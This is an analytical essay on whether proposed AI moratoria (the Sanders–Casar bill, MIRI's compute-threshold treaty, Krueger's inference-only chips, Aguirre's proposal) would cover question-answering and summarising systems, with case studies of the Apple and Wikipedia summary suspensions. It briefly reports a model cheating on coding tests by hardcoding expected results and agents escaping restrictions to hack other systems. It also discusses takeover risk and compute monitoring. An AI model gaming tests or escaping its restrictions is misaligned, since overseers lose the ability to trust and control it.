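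A summariser stays a summariser unless someone connects it to other systems, as OpenAI and Instacart chose to do when they built a shopping plugin. When judging an existing product, it is therefore reasonable not to treat such additions as a fault in the tool. This reasoning is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model, because the developer can foresee what others will do with it. A company can watch for misuse and withdraw access if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for download.

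*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that models become more like agents as companies train them on harder problems, whether or not anyone intends it. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests by writing the expected results into its code. This is good evidence of unintended behaviour, but the model was already working as a coding agent, so it is weak evidence about whether a system trained only to answer questions would start to take initiative.

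The product histories do not test Armstrong's argument. Managers decided to add browsing, memory and purchasing, and there is no sign that they did so because a model had recommended it. Researchers could test the argument by asking models for plans to reach many different goals, where one workable plan gives the model new access to accounts or computers, and varying how much that access helps. Even a model that recommended the access only when that was the best plan would support the argument, which does not depend on the tool wanting anything.

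## Whether a pause on AI development should cover these systems

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt on developing or deploying a technology, either for a time or until conditions are met. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed several for AI since 2023. The main proposals do not target search summaries, but some could stop them because companies use the same general models to write summaries and to run agents.

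A hypothetical charity that advises tenants uses an AI assistant to find passages in housing law and court guidance and summarise them for its volunteers. The assistant cannot send letters or file claims. The charity rents a large general model from a leading AI company and would like to move to a better one next year. Whether a moratorium would hinder the charity depends on how the rules define what must stop.

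### Tests of capability

The first well-known proposal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, in March 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later Senate bill, quotes the letter's central demand that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. If they had, the charity could have kept using GPT-4 but would have waited longer for a successor. It would also have struggled to tell which successors the letter covered, since the letter did not explain how to measure a system's power.

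In October 2025 the same institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that summarises housing law falls far short of this, but an oracle could meet the description, which does not require a system to act on what it works out.

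On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

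Earlier that month, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold. It covered any system that matched human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the earlier wording could have outlawed a model that many people use only to ask questions.

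The sponsors' reasons are mostly about agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes AI agents that escaped their restrictions and hacked into other companies' systems, although it also mentions new viruses that people made with AI. In an interview for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Sanders worried about a system that "could act independently of human control". But the performance test does not require such independence, and the sponsors' summary lists no exemption for systems that only answer questions.

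Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, but it also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion covers almost any language model, since a model that can write a true sentence about a landlord's duties can also write a false one. The new department would presumably read it more narrowly.

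The weapons characteristic is harder to dismiss as loose drafting. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 probably has it. If the charity rented that model to explain eviction notices, its assistant would run on a model with a banned characteristic, even if volunteers only ever asked about rent.

### Limits on computing power

Stan reports that, for the temporary pause, the bill defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs, and their number is a rough measure of the size of a training run.

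Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Karnofsky criticised the same institute in 2012, when it had a different name. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

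Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens of training text (words and pieces of words), and then by six. Llama-3-8B, the small Meta model that An and colleagues connected to Wikipedia, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23

The table shows how each proposal would affect someone who wanted to repeat this run or one of three others. The DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from Scher and colleagues. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published its own.

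| Training run | Operations | MIRI draft | Sanders and Casar's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | No effect |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Ban | No effect |
| Llama-3-70B | 6 × 10^24 | Ban | No effect |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Ban | Pause |

Under the MIRI draft, even a model small enough for the charity to run on its own computer would need an international body's approval if a company trained it today. The retriever could be exempt, since a method like BM25 takes no training.

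The draft lets people keep using existing models. This helps retrieval systems more than most, because they can take in new facts without new training. A 2026 model's training data can't include a housing law from 2028, but the retriever can still find the law and add it to the model's input. The charity would miss out on better reasoning and fewer errors, but its answers could stay up to date.

Scher and colleagues also want explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. The model behind a housing-law assistant learned from text of every kind and can probably also write computer code, even though the assistant sounds application-specific. The carve-out would suit a small model trained only to sort legal documents, but probably not a new general model, whatever its owner planned to do with it.

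A fixed threshold for training operations also becomes less restrictive each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold the same drop would take about seven months. Both papers therefore propose limits on AI research as well as on training, which makes the plan considerably more intrusive.

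Barnett, who is also at MIRI, says the plan concentrates on training because inspectors can find it much more easily. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people use AI, either by looking for forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models. That monitoring might also cover a volunteer's question about a broken boiler.

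In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, proposes building the second kind of check into the hardware. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could do nothing but run approved models. The charity could carry on if its model was on the approved list. But a chip that runs an approved model for summaries can also run it inside an agent, so Krueger's design limits progress in AI but not what people do with the AI they have.

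Sanders had proposed a less targeted measure in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres, whether they were meant for summaries, agents or training runs. If the moratorium affected the charity at all, it would be through the price of renting a model.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

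*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closest to a rule written for question-answering systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would bar systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. The charity's assistant is fairly general and fairly intelligent but has almost no autonomy, so his proposal would allow it.

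*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, lists general but passive oracles among the systems that companies should keep developing. Aguirre writes that a tool "isn't inherently unsafe", and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. But he thinks systems with two of the three properties will still take major efforts to manage. One danger he expects is that AI helpers will replace search engines as the place where companies persuade people and make money from them.

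In March 2025, Aguirre published his judgement that such tools are "probably manageable" as long as they remain about as powerful as the best systems at the time. A question-answering system built on a late-2026 model still lacks autonomy, but it is well above that level of power.

Of Aguirre's three properties, generality and intelligence are mostly features of the model, while autonomy depends largely on the software around it, as ChatGPT's plugins showed. A rule based on all three is therefore easy to apply to a finished product but hard to apply to a model in training. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties, with legal protection for those who build more limited ones.

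Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require the leading laboratories to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Unlike a limit on operations, that wait applies to only one use of a model. It does not concern tenants and their volunteers, although the rules on risky training could still delay the charity's next model.

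### An exemption for answers

One argument for exempting question-answering systems from a pause is that they pose little of the risk that motivates it. Scher and colleagues write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". A system that cannot act has no direct way to take over, and there is little pressure on a summariser to steer events. The benefits are also large and widespread. A volunteer who finds the right paragraph in two minutes can see more tenants in a day, and clinics, schools and small firms that could never afford a research department save time in similar ways. Supporters of a pause also have a tactical reason to exempt these systems, since banning search summaries would presumably lose votes.

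One argument for including these systems in a pause is that the same model can be used to answer questions or to act as an agent. If the rules exempted training runs meant for question answering, every laboratory would have a reason to describe its largest model as a search model, and could turn it into an agent later. An inspector at the data centre could count the operations but could not tell from the count how the model would be used. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous system covers this case by including systems that are not dangerous themselves but that somebody could modify to become so.

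Some answers are also dangerous even if no AI agent acts on them. An exemption for systems that "only answer questions" would cover an oracle that designed a new pathogen on request, as well as the housing assistant.

Much of this conflict goes away if the exemption applies to using models and not to training them. Regulators could limit how large a model anyone may train, whatever its purpose, and separately allow people to run existing models in systems that only display text. Inspectors could check with some confidence that a system only displays text, for the reason Byrnes gave. Web search connects a system to the outside world, so the rule would have to let the system fetch pages but control where it sends requests, as EchoLeak showed. The charity could keep using its current assistant but would not get the upgrade.

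This arrangement still needs an exception for models whose answers alone could help to kill many people. Whether to allow such a model would depend on its test results and the safeguards around it. Being limited to retrieving and summarising would count in a product's favour, but would not be decisive.

### Acting before the evidence is in

People who want to halt a technology whose effects are uncertain often appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is a modest claim, because it rules out only one reason for delay and applies only to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures.

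A stronger version of the precautionary principle, from a 1998 meeting of scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong principle forbids everything, including the precautions it requires, because precautions have risks too. If a regulator switched off Google's medical summaries until the company proved them safe, some patients would escape bad advice and others would never learn that their symptoms were urgent, and no one could show in advance which group would be larger. Sunstein was more sympathetic to precaution against catastrophes, where the worst outcome is so bad that society may reasonably accept losses to avoid it without knowing the odds.

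The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle fits a possible loss of control over superintelligence fairly well, but it fits search summaries badly because most of their known harms are limited and a company can withdraw the feature within hours.

Waiting for evidence can also fail, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Cars are the usual example of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. In 1900 a government could have planned cities around something else, but nobody foresaw the traffic. By 1970 the traffic was obvious, but many people lived in suburbs that depended on cars.

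Collingridge thought prediction was mostly hopeless, but he did not conclude that governments should halt whatever they cannot predict. He recommended keeping technology correctable by choosing designs whose faults show up early and are easy to fix.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the speed of correction. Suppose a new summary feature saves the public 10 million hours a month if it works. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case it does net damage worth 40 million hours a month until somebody finds the fault and removes the feature. A six-month study before release would reveal the fault. Waiting for the study then costs, on average,

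0.8 × 6 × 10 = 48 million hours

while releasing at once and removing the feature after T months costs

0.2 × 40 × T = 8T million hours

Releasing first is better if people find and fix the fault within six months. If the damage continues for ten years, the second figure is 960 million hours, and the study is a bargain. (The numbers are invented, but T matters in the same way whatever they are.)

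Some unintended effects of AI summaries are much easier to reverse than others. People can see a false statement about a publisher or dangerous advice about diet, and the company can delete it within days, though sometimes only after pressure from a newspaper or a court. The loss of visits to websites builds up over years, and a local paper that has closed does not reopen when the search page changes, nor can an anonymous writer who has been named become anonymous again.

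It seems reasonable to correct most faults of summarisers after release and reserve advance study for irreversible effects. Releasing a feature gradually helps with both. Countries that get the feature later can serve as a comparison group, as Germany and France did for AI Overviews. A general halt on summarisers would be hard to justify by their unintended consequences alone, particularly because a halt, as a purposeful action in Merton's sense, would have unforeseen consequences of its own. For example, some people who lost their search summaries would probably ask a less careful chatbot instead.

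The reasoning changes for the most capable models. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause on grounds close to Collingridge's dilemma: nobody can predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and once it exists, controls on training are no longer enough. Barnett adds that even an honest government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If they are right that such a model might be catastrophic, T is effectively infinite and correction after release is not a workable plan. Much of the disagreement about a moratorium is over whether they are right about that risk.

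### Objections to any moratorium

Critics of moratoria have good arguments, and proponents concede several. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and end the American lead. They also admit that tracking chips and interviewing researchers about their work would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

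That estimate supports the most common objection, that a country that stops alone only changes who gets there first. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause for this reason, Roll Call reports. President Trump, who was hosting China's leader that week, described AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. Krueger answers that inference-only chips would make secret training very hard, and that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The remainder may not be negligible. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, 0.1% would be 20,000, which is within the range that Barnett gives for training a leading model, but one owner would have to gather or link them to use them that way.

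Other critics doubt that anyone can write the rule. After the October 2025 statement, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that it did not explain how to carry out a ban, according to the Center for AI Safety. The essayist Scott Alexander replied that a consensus statement can motivate people to work out the details. The Sanders bill has since supplied some, but its treatment of question-answering systems suggests that Ball had a point. The earlier definition might cover existing chatbots, while the one that followed three weeks later probably does not.

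Many governments would prefer no new rules specific to AI. Forkast reports that in September 2026 the G20 endorsed principles that advise against creating AI regulators and favour each sector's existing rules. This approach has clear advantages for summarisers. Defamation law dealt with the Munich publisher's complaint without a theory of AI, and medical regulators know more about dangerous advice than a new department would. The approach works less well for dangers that belong to no sector, such as a model that helps with weapons.

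Polls suggest that the public sides with the proponents, at least on superintelligence. Around two thirds of American adults said in 2025 that nobody should create it until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all. This does not show whether the same people would give up the AI summaries above their search results. The Sanders bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who shares the sponsors' worry, asked for "a more measured approach".

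### Two summarisers that stopped

Two organisations have suspended AI summaries of their own accord, one after false statements and the other before most readers had seen any.

In late 2024 Apple gave newer iPhones a feature that condensed several notifications from one app into a line or two. The feature reached British users in December, and within days it had summarised a set of BBC News alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was under arrest for the murder of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The line appeared beside the BBC's logo, so a reader would naturally have blamed the BBC.

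The BBC complained to Apple on 13 December. More errors followed in January, including a summary that said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship when he had not yet played the final. Apple first promised to label the summaries clearly. On 16 January 2025, it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and the change reached the public later that month. Other apps still had summaries, which were shown in italics.

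The news summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now had to opt in, and Apple warned them that summarising could change the meaning of a headline. Apple does not appear to have published error rates for either version, so it is unclear whether the summaries became more accurate or Apple only became more open about their errors. The five weeks Apple took to suspend the earlier version was quick by the standards of regulation, but during that time it could have put false news under the BBC's name at any moment.

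Wikipedia's suspension was much faster. In early June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation told editors about a two-week trial on its mobile site, in which a tenth of readers could open a short AI summary at the top of some articles. An open model from Cohere had written the summaries, which were labelled as unverified. Editors objected at once. They feared that putting unchecked text at the top of the page would damage Wikipedia's reputation for careful sourcing and bypass the process by which volunteers agree on an article's text. The foundation paused the trial within days.

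No particular error caused the pause, which prevented the trial from showing how often the summaries were wrong or how readers would have used them. The foundation said that it still wanted to make articles easier to read, but that it would involve editors in any such plan. English Wikipedia's editors went further in August 2025 by adopting a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing.

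Both suspensions caused little disruption because each feature was added to a service that worked without it, so the alerts and the articles were still available. The same was true when Google removed its overviews about liver tests. In all three cases, outsiders or volunteers noticed the problem and had enough influence to get a response, which a single patient or a small business often would not have.

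Wikipedia's decision applied only to its own site. People who searched Google for the same subjects that June could still read an AI summary drawn partly from the articles the editors had protected, and the editors had no say in how that summary was written.
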